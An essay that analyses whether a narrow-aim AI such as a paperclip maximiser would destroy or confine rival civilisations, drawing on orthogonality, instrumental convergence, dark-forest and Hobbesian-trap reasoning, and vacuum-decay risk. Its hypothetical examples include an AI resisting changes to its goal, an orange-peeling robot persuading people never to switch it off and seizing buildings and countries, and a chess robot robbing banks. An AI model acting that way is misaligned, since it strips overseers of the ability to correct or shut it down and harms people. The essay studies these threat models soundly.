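# When an AI with a narrow aim would try to stop other civilisations, and whether peace is possible

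## The scenario and the argument behind it

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes discuss a hypothetical case in which a very powerful AI meets another civilisation, or expects to meet one, and decides to destroy, disarm or confine it. The AI could decide this without hating anyone, because it concludes that it could better achieve its single aim with the others out of the way. Whether it would be right depends partly on the aim, partly on the physics of fighting across space, and partly on whether the two sides could make a bargain and keep it.

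Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips controls the Milky Way, and a civilisation of similar strength controls Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a war between these two galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He assumed that each side can use the matter and energy of its whole galaxy almost freely, which makes it a Kardashev III civilisation on a scale that ranks civilisations by the energy they command. He also assumed that the two are matched to within about a factor of ten and that neither can break known physics. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so the AI sees its neighbour as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a reply to any message takes at least five million years to arrive.

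### Goals, means and what counts as stopping

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The AI "wants" paperclips only in the sense that it picks whichever plan it expects to produce the most of them, and it need not feel anything. Mines, telescopes and warships matter to it as means. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* shows how different the means can be from the goal, using the example of a robot called Peelie that cares only about peeling oranges. Peelie has reason to earn money for oranges and knives, and to persuade people never to switch it off. It also has reason to seize the building it is in, and to seize the country in case people there would otherwise stop it from seizing the building.

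The paperclip AI has a narrow aim, meaning that its final goal concerns one kind of thing and gives no weight to anything else. An AI with a narrow aim may still be superb at physics, diplomacy and war. The paperclip AI is also a maximiser, an agent that always prefers more of what it aims at and never has enough. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips would have a narrow aim without being a maximiser, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubted that it would be much safer. After making its 32 paperclips, it could use further resources to check and recheck that there really were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep going if it had nothing better to do with the resources.

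In this argument, a civilisation is any group or system that can plan and act on a large scale, whether its members are human, alien or AIs. Treating one as a single actor is a simplification. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, pointed out that an alien population might be as divided as the human one, with factions pursuing different aims, and that a change of leadership could reverse the course of an encounter partway through. Such a change is a real possibility over the five million years that one exchange with Andromeda takes.

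Stopping a civilisation means destroying it, disarming it, confining it or preventing it from arising. A paperclip maximiser would choose whichever of these led to the most paperclips. If it could confine the Andromedans to one star system and mine the others, it might not kill them.

Bostrom argued that an AI clever enough to run a galaxy could still have a goal as trivial as making paperclips. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. More of that skill would make the AI better at producing paperclips, but would not itself determine the AI's goal. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be moved by them. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to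 act without some desire. Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume's view, however. An agent might understand morality perfectly and have some other desire strong enough to override it, or it might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral facts. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it does not show that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser.

### The argument in five premises

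The case for expecting the AI to move against Andromeda can be set out like this:

1. The AI has one aim, and nothing else restrains it.
2. The AI does better by that aim if it stops the other civilisation, because that civilisation holds resources, may endanger the AI, or does things the aim condemns.
3. The AI can stop the other civilisation for less than it gains by doing so.
4. No agreement would serve the aim as well.
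5. The AI could not rely on any agreement.

Therefore the AI will try to stop the other civilisation.

Premise (1) requires that the AI have no second goal, such as a reluctance to kill, that could outweigh the paperclips, and that no third party be strong enough to punish it. People disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a narrow aim. Bostrom thought that a simple goal would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. AISafety.info concedes that people are unlikely to make such a powerful machine care about only one thing, but argues that the same reasoning applies to any strong optimiser whose goals differ from those of the people around it, however complicated those goals are. Peelie's reasons for wanting money and security do carry over to such an optimiser, but the step to destroying everyone else carries over less clearly, because a complicated set of goals may include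 some small concern for others, and that may be enough when sparing them requires little sacrifice.

The three reasons in premise (2) are independent, and the paperclip AI has only the first two. Andromeda contains metal, and the Andromedans might one day want the Milky Way's. But the AI's aim does not concern how the Andromedans live. An AI whose aim was that nobody anywhere should ever make a staple would have the third reason, because a single staple factory in Andromeda would violate that aim, even if it posed no danger and used a negligible amount of steel.

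The first two reasons are usually supported by what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. He counted resources among these means, and concluded that even an AI devoted to the decimals of pi would often have reason to gather matter without limit and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. He added a qualification that applies directly to Andromeda. His clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious rival. He wrote that if a superintelligence suspects others exist, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands, and may change the result. The best-known argument for premise (2) is therefore strongest when the AI has no rival of equal strength.

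Premise (3) depends on whether a war gains more than it uses up, and the AI measures both in paperclips. Millidge thought the premise false between well-prepared equals, because the attacker would usually use more resources in the war than it could gain from the conquered galaxy. He allowed two exceptions: a young civilisation that has not yet learned to protect itself, and an attacker with an ideological dislike of the defender. He called this dislike "irrational", and the quotation marks are his. They are justified, because a war that loses more matter than it wins may still serve the aims of the AI that abhors staples.

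Some invented figures show how the last two premises work. Suppose the AI expects 100 units of paperclips if it leaves Andromeda alone and keeps up its guard, and 110 if it attacks, after subtracting the cost of the war and allowing for the chance of losing. Premise (3) then holds. Now the Andromedans offer a treaty under which both sides scrap most of their defences. If the treaty would bring the AI only 105 units even with everyone honouring it, the AI prefers war, and the honesty of the Andromedans makes no difference. That is premise (4) at work. Suppose instead that the treaty would bring 120 units if the Andromedans keep it and 60 if they cheat. With a probability *p* that they keep it, the treaty is worth

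120*p* + 60(1 − *p*),

which exceeds 110 only if *p* is greater than 5/6. An AI that puts the chance at 70 per cent values the treaty at 102 and attacks, although it would rather have had an honoured treaty than a war. That is premise (5).

Either premise alone is enough to rule out peace by agreement. If no deal is as good as stopping the other side, the parties' trustworthiness doesn't matter, and if the AI can't rely on any deal, the terms don't matter. Anyone who defends the possibility of a treaty therefore has to describe a single agreement that is both good enough and dependable enough. The argument could also work with a premise weaker than (4) or (5), that every possible agreement is either too meagre or too easy to break.

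A general reason to doubt (4) is that war destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some divisions should leave both better off than fighting would. Peace does not always need an agreement. If attacking Andromeda would bring the AI 90 units and leaving it alone would bring 100, the AI will not attack, whatever it thinks of treaties. Premises (4) and (5) matter only if (2) and (3) hold.

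### Where the idea comes from

The idea of killer machines first appeared in fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* traces the name to Fred Saberhagen, whose story "Fortress Ship" appeared in January 1963 and began a long series about AI-controlled warships that erase life from whole worlds. In the stories, a people remembered only as the Builders made the machines to exterminate a rival species. The machines did so, exterminated the Builders as well, and moved on to everyone else. Theodore Sturgeon had already used the theme in 1948, when he wrote about a doomsday weapon left over from an ancient war. Premise (2) needs no argument for a Berserker, because its final goal is to end life, and no lasting agreement that left anyone alive could satisfy it. Even so, Saberhagen's machines sometimes spare human collaborators who are useful as a means to that goal.

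David Brin, a scientist and science fiction writer, brought the idea into the study of extraterrestrial life with a 1983 paper on what he called the Great Silence. A species spreading slowly from star to star could fill the galaxy in about 60 million years, which is short compared with the age of the Earth, yet nobody seems to have come here. One explanation Brin considered was "deadly probes". A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, so whoever launches one may eventually have them everywhere. In *Xenology*, an essay on the same puzzle, Brin described two ways such probes might become deadly. A civilisation might release something like the Berserkers by accident, or a paranoid species that wanted no competitors might send out probes that wait for new radio signals and bomb the source. Brin credited the second variant to the novelist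 Gregory Benford.

Brin took deadly probes seriously as an explanation because only one species needs to build them. Most explanations of the silence require every species to behave alike, for example by all staying at home or all destroying themselves, so one exception undermines them. A lecture summary of the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. In the conclusion that Science Frontiers reprinted in *The 'great silence'* (1984), Brin named deadly probes as one of only two hypotheses wholly consistent both with observation and with the principle that species will differ unless something forces them to conform. The other was that colonists ruin the worlds they settle. In the paranoid version, the species acts out of fear, as civilisations do in the later "dark forest" argument, where they hide from one another or strike first.

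The paperclip maximiser scenario involves neither fear nor hatred, and nobody in it intends harm. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in an AI's goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky used such an AI in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), where four billion people will die without a substance that humanity can produce only by working with a paperclip maximiser, which wants the substance for paperclips. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The usual version has two human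 prisoners, and Yudkowsky objected that people cannot pretend to be completely selfish on request. With a paperclip maximiser on the other side, people no longer have the fellow feeling that makes cooperation look easy.

The two lines of thought met in the debate over whether humanity should send messages to the stars. Stephen Hawking's public warning in 2010 about contact with aliens prompted a distinction between human-like invaders and invaders that maximise paperclips. On this view, human-like invaders would have little reason to come, because the same raw materials lie unclaimed all over space and a species that had survived long enough to cross it would probably have become cooperative. A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to visit Earth in particular, because the people there might some day get in its way, for instance by building a rival AI that maximises staples. This contrast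 is too simple, since we can only hope that star-faring species become peaceful, and Brin's paranoid species would be dangerous even without an AI. But it does show that the AI's interest in a civilisation, as distinct from its interest in the metal underneath, depends on whether the civilisation could thwart it.

Nobody has detected a civilisation beyond Earth, and no AI has ever been in a position to choose between war and peace with one, so everything written about the scenario rests on reasoning rather than observation. The silence that Brin wanted to explain is as consistent with an empty galaxy as with deadly probes. Baum and colleagues included an alien AI that escapes its benevolent makers in their catalogue of possible contacts, but they declined to put a probability on any item in it and warned that their guesses about aliens were extrapolations from human experience. They did think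 that any contact with humanity would likely be lopsided. Humans have had radio for about a century, and whoever reached them across interstellar space would almost certainly be far more advanced. Rough equality, as between the Milky Way and Andromeda in Millidge's example, is most plausible late in the history of both sides, when neither has much technology left to discover.

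## Competition for matter and energy

The paperclip AI's first reason for moving against Andromeda is that the galaxy contains metal. Steve Omohundro (2007) argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work.

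Omohundro's example was a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players and that, like Peelie, has some reason to break into other people's machines and rob banks. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that such a system would rather have resources early than late, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. Since most resources are in space, it would try to get there first. Where somebody else already holds them, it has reason to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Omohundro did not settle which of these it would choose.

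*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions and scores the final state of each one, and the agent's goal is the highest total score. Extra resources widen the agent's choice of actions, so they cannot lower the best total it can reach. The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region scores the same. Even there, it loses nothing by carrying out a plan that produces more resources than it uses, as solar panels generate more energy than it took to make them. An AI that cared about paperclips only inside the Milky Way would be indifferent to what happened in Andromeda, but could still score higher by stripping that galaxy of its resources.

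Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that the agent will trade only while trade brings in more than force would. This answers Omohundro's open question in principle. But the regions in the model follow fixed rules and do not plan a defence, so an estimate of what the agent would lose by using force against an equal has to come from another source.

Bostrom thought that an AI might keep expanding even if each new star were worth very little to it, because expansion would take few further resources once it had built a single self-replicating probe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant galaxies, for example to build computers that work out the best use of the planet, or to put more defences around it. But he allowed that an AI competing with others of similar power might decide that expansion wasn't worth the resources.

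### When moderate resources are enough

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin denied that a desire for vast resources follows from merely having a goal. He accepted that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals, but asked what "promotes" means. An action seems to promote a goal if it raises the chance of success, but it is hard to say what the chance must rise above. Suppose a job applicant will certainly get the job if she writes to either the chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if she does not write to the chair. Writing to the chair gives her no better chance than not writing to the chair, yet it guarantees her the job. Sharadin's solution was to treat promotion as a comparison between an action and a particular alternative.

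The case for dangerous AIs then depends on what extreme resources are compared with. Almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but agents will seldom face that choice, and Sharadin pointed out that a guaranteed basic income would prevent it. The worrying claim is that almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Sharadin thought this plainly false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

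The million might help a little if the store turned out to be shut, but not enough to justify the trouble of getting it. So Sharadin seems right about goals in general. But this doesn't make the Andromedans much safer, because he granted that extreme resources do help when the goal requires them, and a maximiser's goal always does. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow raised a related doubt by considering an agent whose desires are selected at random. He concluded that we should not give better than even odds to its choosing to acquire resources. But the paperclip AI's desire isn't selected at random in the scenario. The two philosophers' arguments do require us to restrict what premise (2) claims about resources to open-ended aims.

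### How much the AI would risk

An AI can have a use for Andromeda and still have no reason to fight for it. Suppose that the AI and the Andromedans dispute a stock of resources, and that the AI can either have half of it for certain or fight for all of it with a 50 per cent chance of winning. War would destroy a fifth of the stock, so the winner would get 0.8 of the original amount and the loser would get nothing. Suppose also that the AI maximises expected value, weighing each outcome by its probability, as it did with the treaty. Its choice then depends on how the value it places on a share *r* increases with *r*.

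| Value of a share *r* | Half for certain | War at even odds | Chance of winning above which war is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 62.5% |
| square root of *r* | 0.71 | 0.45 | 79% |
| *r* squared | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% |

Only the third AI fights at even odds. Half the stock already gives the second AI most of what it could ever get, so it would lose far more by defeat than it would gain by victory. The third AI values half the stock at only a quarter of the value of the whole, so it will readily risk its half for an even chance of getting everything.

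The first row fits an aim such as making as many paperclips as possible, since the billionth tonne of metal makes as many paperclips as the first. At even odds of winning, an AI with this aim would accept an even split rather than fight if fighting would destroy anything at all. If Bostrom was right that simple goals are the easiest to build into an AI, this shape is probably the most likely of the three for a narrow aim. The second row fits an aim where the AI uses up the best opportunities first, such as discovering as many theorems as possible when each is harder to find than the last.

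Aims that fit the third row are harder to think of. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that value might grow faster than in proportion to resources for some civilisations. An example would be an AI that wanted as many pairs of minds as possible to be in conversation, because doubling the number of minds roughly quadruples the number of pairs. But the paper also notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut the distant parts of a civilisation off from one another. An aim that depends on contact therefore gains little from territory far outside the civilisation's own supercluster, the large group of galaxies it belongs to.

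Aims with a threshold are more troubling. Suppose the AI wants to build one machine that needs 60 per cent of the disputed matter, and has no use for a smaller one. Half the matter is then worthless to it, so it would rather fight a war it will almost certainly lose than accept an even split.

The three shapes also matter less than the table suggests when an AI is risking only part of what it has. Suppose the AI has other holdings, ten times as large as the disputed stock, that it would keep even if it lost. The second AI will now fight if its chance of winning is above about 63 per cent, down from 79, and the third if its chance is above about 62 per cent, up from 39. Both thresholds are now close to that of the AI that simply counts paperclips, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. So an AI whose aim makes it cautious about risking its whole galaxy might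 still be fairly willing to fight over a few border stars.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Some goals have a point at which the AI has all it needs. The AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips is one example, though its rechecking gives it a use for further resources. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gave the arithmetic for duplicated efforts. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

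1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 90 per cent, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent, while a tenth adds less than one part in a billion.

An AI in this position has very little reason to attack an equal. Suppose its chance of failure is one in a million with half the disputed stock, and one in ten million with the four fifths left after a victory. If defeat would leave it with no paperclips, war would be the better choice only if the AI were more than 99.9999 per cent sure of winning.

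The same AI might still take whatever it could get without giving up anything it values. On that condition, a gain of one part in a billion is enough to justify sending a probe to an empty star, or to one whose inhabitants can't resist. How much the AI would lose by sparing them is a separate question. Even if its goal can be satisfied, the AI also has a reason to worry about anyone who might destroy its paperclips, however little it wants their metal.

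Vallstrom went further and suggested that diminishing returns might remove the incentive to colonise entire galaxies, which would help explain why astronomers see no galaxy-spanning civilisations. His evidence is mostly about people. Life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount, and in many rich countries, using more resources no longer adds much to well-being. Research productivity has also declined. He also thought that old civilisations and their AIs would be under evolutionary pressure to cooperate, and would want a good reason before doing anything as disruptive as taking over a galaxy.

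His definition of diminishing returns is much stricter than the usual one in economics. Returns count as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root of the resources, even the hundredth root. A logarithm meets this definition. The cautious AI in the second row of the table does not, and a plain count of paperclips is even further from meeting it.

An AI that did meet the definition would be very reluctant to fight for a galaxy. Suppose it values its holdings by the logarithm of the number of stars, that the disputed galaxy has 100 billion of them, and that defeat would leave it with one. Half the galaxy is then worth 24.6, and the four fifths left after a victory are worth 25.1, so the AI would need a 98 per cent chance of winning to prefer war to an even split. It would still expand through an empty universe, because going from a billion stars to ten billion is worth as much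 to it as going from one star to ten. If self-replicating probes let it make the larger expansion with few more of its own resources than the smaller one, it has reason to do both.

So Vallstrom's argument does not cover a maximiser whose returns stay constant. He could reply that no such AI would come to rule a galaxy, because evolution would favour cooperative ones. That is possible where many AIs compete and reproduce, but less convincing for a single AI that already controls its surroundings, since evolution requires a population. A single paperclip maximiser would also be enough to undermine the argument as an explanation of the silence, a weakness it shares with most other explanations.

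### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI that wants to do as much computing as possible may have a special reason to stop its neighbours from using energy. Sandberg and his co-authors started from a law of physics known as Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. A computer can avoid most erasing by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> degrees. A given store of energy would then pay for about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as it does today.

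On these figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy at the end of the wait would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now. The AI should therefore gather fuel and then go dormant, or "aestivate", the term for animals sleeping through a hot summer. Anyone who burns fuel early destroys nearly all the computation it could have supported. Sandberg and his co-authors expected a dormant civilisation to leave machines on guard to keep invaders out and to stop young civilisations from wasting resources, for example by launching self-replicating probes.

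The AI would have little reason to object to a civilisation that used only its sun's light. A typical star radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life, and the AI could use the rest later. Sandberg and his co-authors thought the loss too small to be worth preventing. The AI would have more reason to object to a neighbour that consumed the matter of the stars themselves.

The same reasoning gives equally matched civilisations a reason to avoid war, because fighting would use up matter and energy they are saving for later. Sandberg and colleagues pointed out that using resources now makes sense only if it prevents larger losses later. They thought that two mature civilisations might fight, keep to a border, or join together if their aims were compatible.

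All this depends on physics that *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) disputes. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else. The aestivation argument assumes that the entropy must go into the background radiation, a summary that Sandberg confirmed to his critics was fair. But it could go into any store of matter not yet in equilibrium. If the AI has two bodies at different temperatures, heat flowing from the hotter to the colder can drive an engine that clears the memory and moves the entropy into the colder body. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky.

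The AI therefore loses nothing by starting straight away. Waiting becomes worthwhile only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within that matter, which are still enormous. Bennett and his co-authors noted that this applies to any activity that creates disorder, including moving matter into particular arrangements. They were thinking of galactic art projects, but the same reasoning applies to making paperclips.

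Their objection seems to refute the claim that the AI should sleep, but it does less to remove the AI's reasons for interfering with its neighbours. Early use loses nothing only if the user keeps its disorder in stores that it controls. A neighbour that lets its heat escape into today's sky gives up a later bonus, so the AI would still have some reason to stop this waste. Even a careful neighbour uses up matter that the AI could have used.

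Bennett and colleagues also found that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize even inert matter. With a little of it, the AI could build a container that traps some of the background radiation, then run its engine on the temperature difference between the trapped radiation and its warmer stores. They warned that a more realistic model of the cosmos might remove the benefit of waiting even in the far future. The figure of 10<sup>30</sup> should therefore count for little in the case for premise (2), although the AI would still have the ordinary motive to acquire matter.

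### What a second expanding civilisation takes away

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how much a civilisation loses when another one is expanding too. He suggested that even if advanced aliens tend to renounce worldly gain, a carelessly designed AI could still start such an expansion by accident. In his model, both civilisations spread in all directions at the same constant speed, and whichever reaches a place first owns all of it, without sharing or fighting. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, each can reach only a limited volume of space even if it meets nobody.

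In Olson's main case, the second civilisation begins to expand at the moment when it first sees the other one doing so. By then it is already late. Light from the first launch has only just arrived, and if the first civilisation travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light, its frontier has covered nine tenths of the distance between them. For two starting points that are 3 billion light years apart, Olson's formulas give these losses, as a share of what each civilisation would have had if it were alone:

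| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Loss to the first civilisation | Loss to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 73% |
| 90% | 4% | 94% |

Faster travel gives the latecomer more space only up to roughly three quarters of the speed of light. Above that, further increases leave it with less space in absolute terms, because the first civilisation's head start grows by more than the latecomer's own reach. If the latecomer sees two such civilisations at right angles to each other in the sky, each 3 billion light years away, they will cut it off in every direction at speeds above about 76 per cent of light speed.

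Olson's formulas also cover two civilisations that start at the same time. At 90 per cent of light speed and the same distance apart, each loses about 43 per cent of the universe within its reach. The Milky Way and Andromeda are very close together on this scale, so if a civilisation started in each at the same time, both would lose close to half. Each would lose far more matter than either galaxy contains, so two paperclip AIs in this position would have reason to fight over that matter as well as each other's metal.

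When one civilisation starts expanding long after another, the latecomer has more to gain from a war but is less able to fight it. With expansion at 90 per cent of light speed, the latecomer would end up with about a twenty-fifth of the first civilisation's territory. The first civilisation loses only 4 per cent, but an AI that maximises paperclips would want even that back if taking it used fewer resources than it gained. This would be easiest while the latecomer was still on one planet and had launched nothing.

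## Stopping others before they become dangerous

Even an AI that has no use for a new civilisation's metal may want to attack while that civilisation is still on one planet, because its inhabitants could become dangerous later. The AI only has to think there is some chance that they will one day destroy its paperclips, and weigh the expected loss against the resources an attack would use now.

### The dark forest argument

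Liu Cixin gave the best-known version of this reasoning in his novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), as part of a science called "cosmic sociology". Its two axioms are that every civilisation's first need is to survive, and that civilisations keep expanding while the total amount of matter stays the same. Liu added two claims. The first, the "chain of suspicion", is that a civilisation cannot find out across light years whether another is peaceful, or whether the other considers it peaceful. The second, the "technological explosion", is that a weak civilisation may advance so fast that it overtakes a strong one before the strong one can react.

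If the AI detects a new civilisation, it cannot rule out that the newcomers are hostile. Asking them would not help, because hostile newcomers would also claim to be peaceful, and the question would reveal where the AI is. The newcomers are weak now, but they may be strong by the time the AI can take a second look. Waiting therefore carries a risk that a successful strike would remove. Every other civilisation can reason this way too, so the survivors keep silent and shoot at whatever they find, like hunters in a dark forest. Liu's argument is more disturbing than Brin's example of a species that is paranoid by temperament, because it is supposed to apply to any civilisation.

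*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) shows that the two axioms alone do not lead to silence and striking first. Ou had to add the novel's further conditions before working out when these choices are equilibria, meaning that no civilisation would gain by being the only one to abandon them. This seems right, because scarce matter gives civilisations a reason to compete, but a civilisation that cares about survival will also avoid a fight it might lose. The argument depends mostly on suspicion and sudden progress.

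The first axiom also needs adjusting for a paperclip maximiser, which would accept some risk of destruction for enough extra paperclips.

### How two peaceful sides can attack each other

Mutual fear can produce a war that neither side wants, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Suppose two civilisations must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to wait or to strike. Both are peaceful, in the sense that each would rather live beside the other than destroy it. The table gives invented values for one side:

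| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Strike | 80 | 40 |

If *q* is the chance that the other side strikes, waiting is worth 100(1 − *q*) and striking is worth 80(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Waiting is better only if *q* is below one third. Two civilisations that trust each other will therefore both wait, while two that expect an attack will both strike and so confirm each other's suspicions. A civilisation that has no idea what to expect, and so treats the two possibilities as equally likely, will strike, because striking is then worth 60 and waiting 50.

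Fear can also spread from a few aggressors to everyone else. Suppose 10 per cent of civilisations always strike, and the rest want peace but will strike if they think the chance of meeting an attacker is too high. For 15 per cent of all civilisations, too high means above 8 per cent. For another 15 per cent it means above 20 per cent, and for the remaining 60 per cent it means above one third. The aggressors alone make the chance 10 per cent, so the first group strikes. This raises the chance to 25 per cent, so the second group strikes. The chance is then 40 per cent, so everyone else strikes too. This happens only if each civilisation works out how the others will reason, so better reasoning does not protect them. Kuusela and Roy (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Higher-order reasoning under intent uncertainty reinforces the Hobbesian trap*.

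On Earth, rivals can sometimes escape the trap by talking. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) questions whether people and aliens could translate each other's languages, and argues that first contact could therefore lead into the trap. Two superintelligent AIs could probably translate each other's messages. But they would find a promise of peace much harder to verify than to understand, especially if it had taken 2.5 million years to arrive.

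The philosopher Steven Firth objected to the logic of fear in a 2023 paper in *Space Policy*. According to Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity*, Firth argued that only civilisations that put avoiding losses first fall into the trap, and that pursuing the large rewards of cooperation makes more sense. He also thought we would know that any aliens we met had evolved in the same physical universe as us and must have cooperated among themselves to develop technology.

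The table shows why rewards matter: if mutual peace is worth 200 instead of 100, waiting is better until the chance of an attack reaches 75 per cent. However, much of the reward Firth had in mind was an exchange of information, and two AIs that have each discovered nearly all the technology there is would have less to teach each other. His evidence about character doesn't apply to the paperclip AI either, because although its makers had to cooperate to build it, the AI itself may never have needed to cooperate with an equal.

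It can also seem best to fight now if war will come sooner or later and later wars will be worse. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) finds the same reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten America. Korhonen wrote that the mathematics was sound, since with any fixed yearly chance of war, war becomes almost certain in the long run. But nuclear forces that could survive a first strike changed the yearly chance, and the war that the planners thought almost inevitable has not happened.

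### Disasters that one civilisation could start

The arguments so far assume that the AI fears an attack, but it might have more to fear from an accident. Jordan Stone argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that some disasters could destroy a civilisation of any size, that a single sufficiently advanced actor could start one, and that nobody could defend against the worst of them.

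His main example is vacuum decay. In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state that the fields filling space can settle into. Our vacuum may be "metastable", meaning a lower state exists but something keeps the fields from reaching it. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this to a boulder resting in a high valley with a deeper one beyond the next hill. If the fields in one small region reached the lower state, a bubble of the new vacuum would spread at nearly the speed of light and change the laws of physics inside it. The bubble would destroy any paperclips it reached, with almost no warning, because it would arrive just behind the light from its creation.

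A tiny chance of such a disaster can become a large one when many actors run it for a long time. If each of *N* star systems has an independent chance *p* of starting one in each century, the formula for repeated attempts applies again, and the chance of at least one disaster within *T* centuries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*NT*</sup>.

If each of a million systems has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster per century, the chance of at least one disaster over a thousand centuries is about 63 per cent. No system in this example wants to harm anyone. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's post, pointed out that settling more planets makes a civilisation safer at first, because some planets can replace others that fail. In his example, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of ruining itself and a one-in-a-million chance of ruining everything. The total risk is lowest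 at about six planets and reaches 63 per cent per century at a million.

This gives an AI that wants its work to last a reason to reduce *N*. If it stopped half the million systems at the start, the chance of disaster would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. But its own systems also count towards *N*, so replacing the others with colonies that drifted apart and made their own decisions would not make it less likely that someone destroyed the universe.

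Stone listed ten kinds of galactic disaster and guessed at the probability of each. Six of them were:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
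| Changes to the fundamental laws or constants of physics | 10% | 100% |

He acknowledged that he had little basis for these numbers. He put most of the speculative physics at 10 per cent just to express uncertainty, and wrote that a conservative figure would be nearer 1 per cent. He also suspected that his list included fewer than half of the real dangers, since a person today is as badly placed to name them as an ancient Roman was to foresee AI.

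Stone concluded that if aliens exist, there is no long-term future. Other civilisations would add to *N*, and humanity could not control them. A bubble might already be on its way. He allowed that civilisations facing the same danger might learn to coordinate or deter one another, and that some might be benevolent. The paperclip AI is in the same position as humanity, because the Andromedans could end its work without attacking it, even if they were much weaker.

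### Whether the danger is real, and whether attacking reduces it

Physicists disagree about whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that invited 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable. Assuming it is, they gave an average chance of 18.8 per cent that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. However, eleven of the 20 put that chance at zero, and five put it at 90 per cent or more. Those five answers alone would bring the average to at least 22 per cent, so the published 18.8 looks too low. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough chance of one in ten that such a weapon is possible, but hardly any respondents held a view near the average.

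Some of those who answered zero argued that the hot early universe, or some violent event in the 13.7 billion years since, would already have set off any decay that technology could cause. Those who gave the highest answers argued that a determined civilisation could eventually do anything physics permits. Stone found this persuasive, so he put vacuum decay at 50 per cent, roughly the chance that the vacuum is metastable. Lukas Finnveden replied under the post that physics also permits a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms. This seems a good answer, because physics can allow a state to exist without giving anyone a way to reach it.

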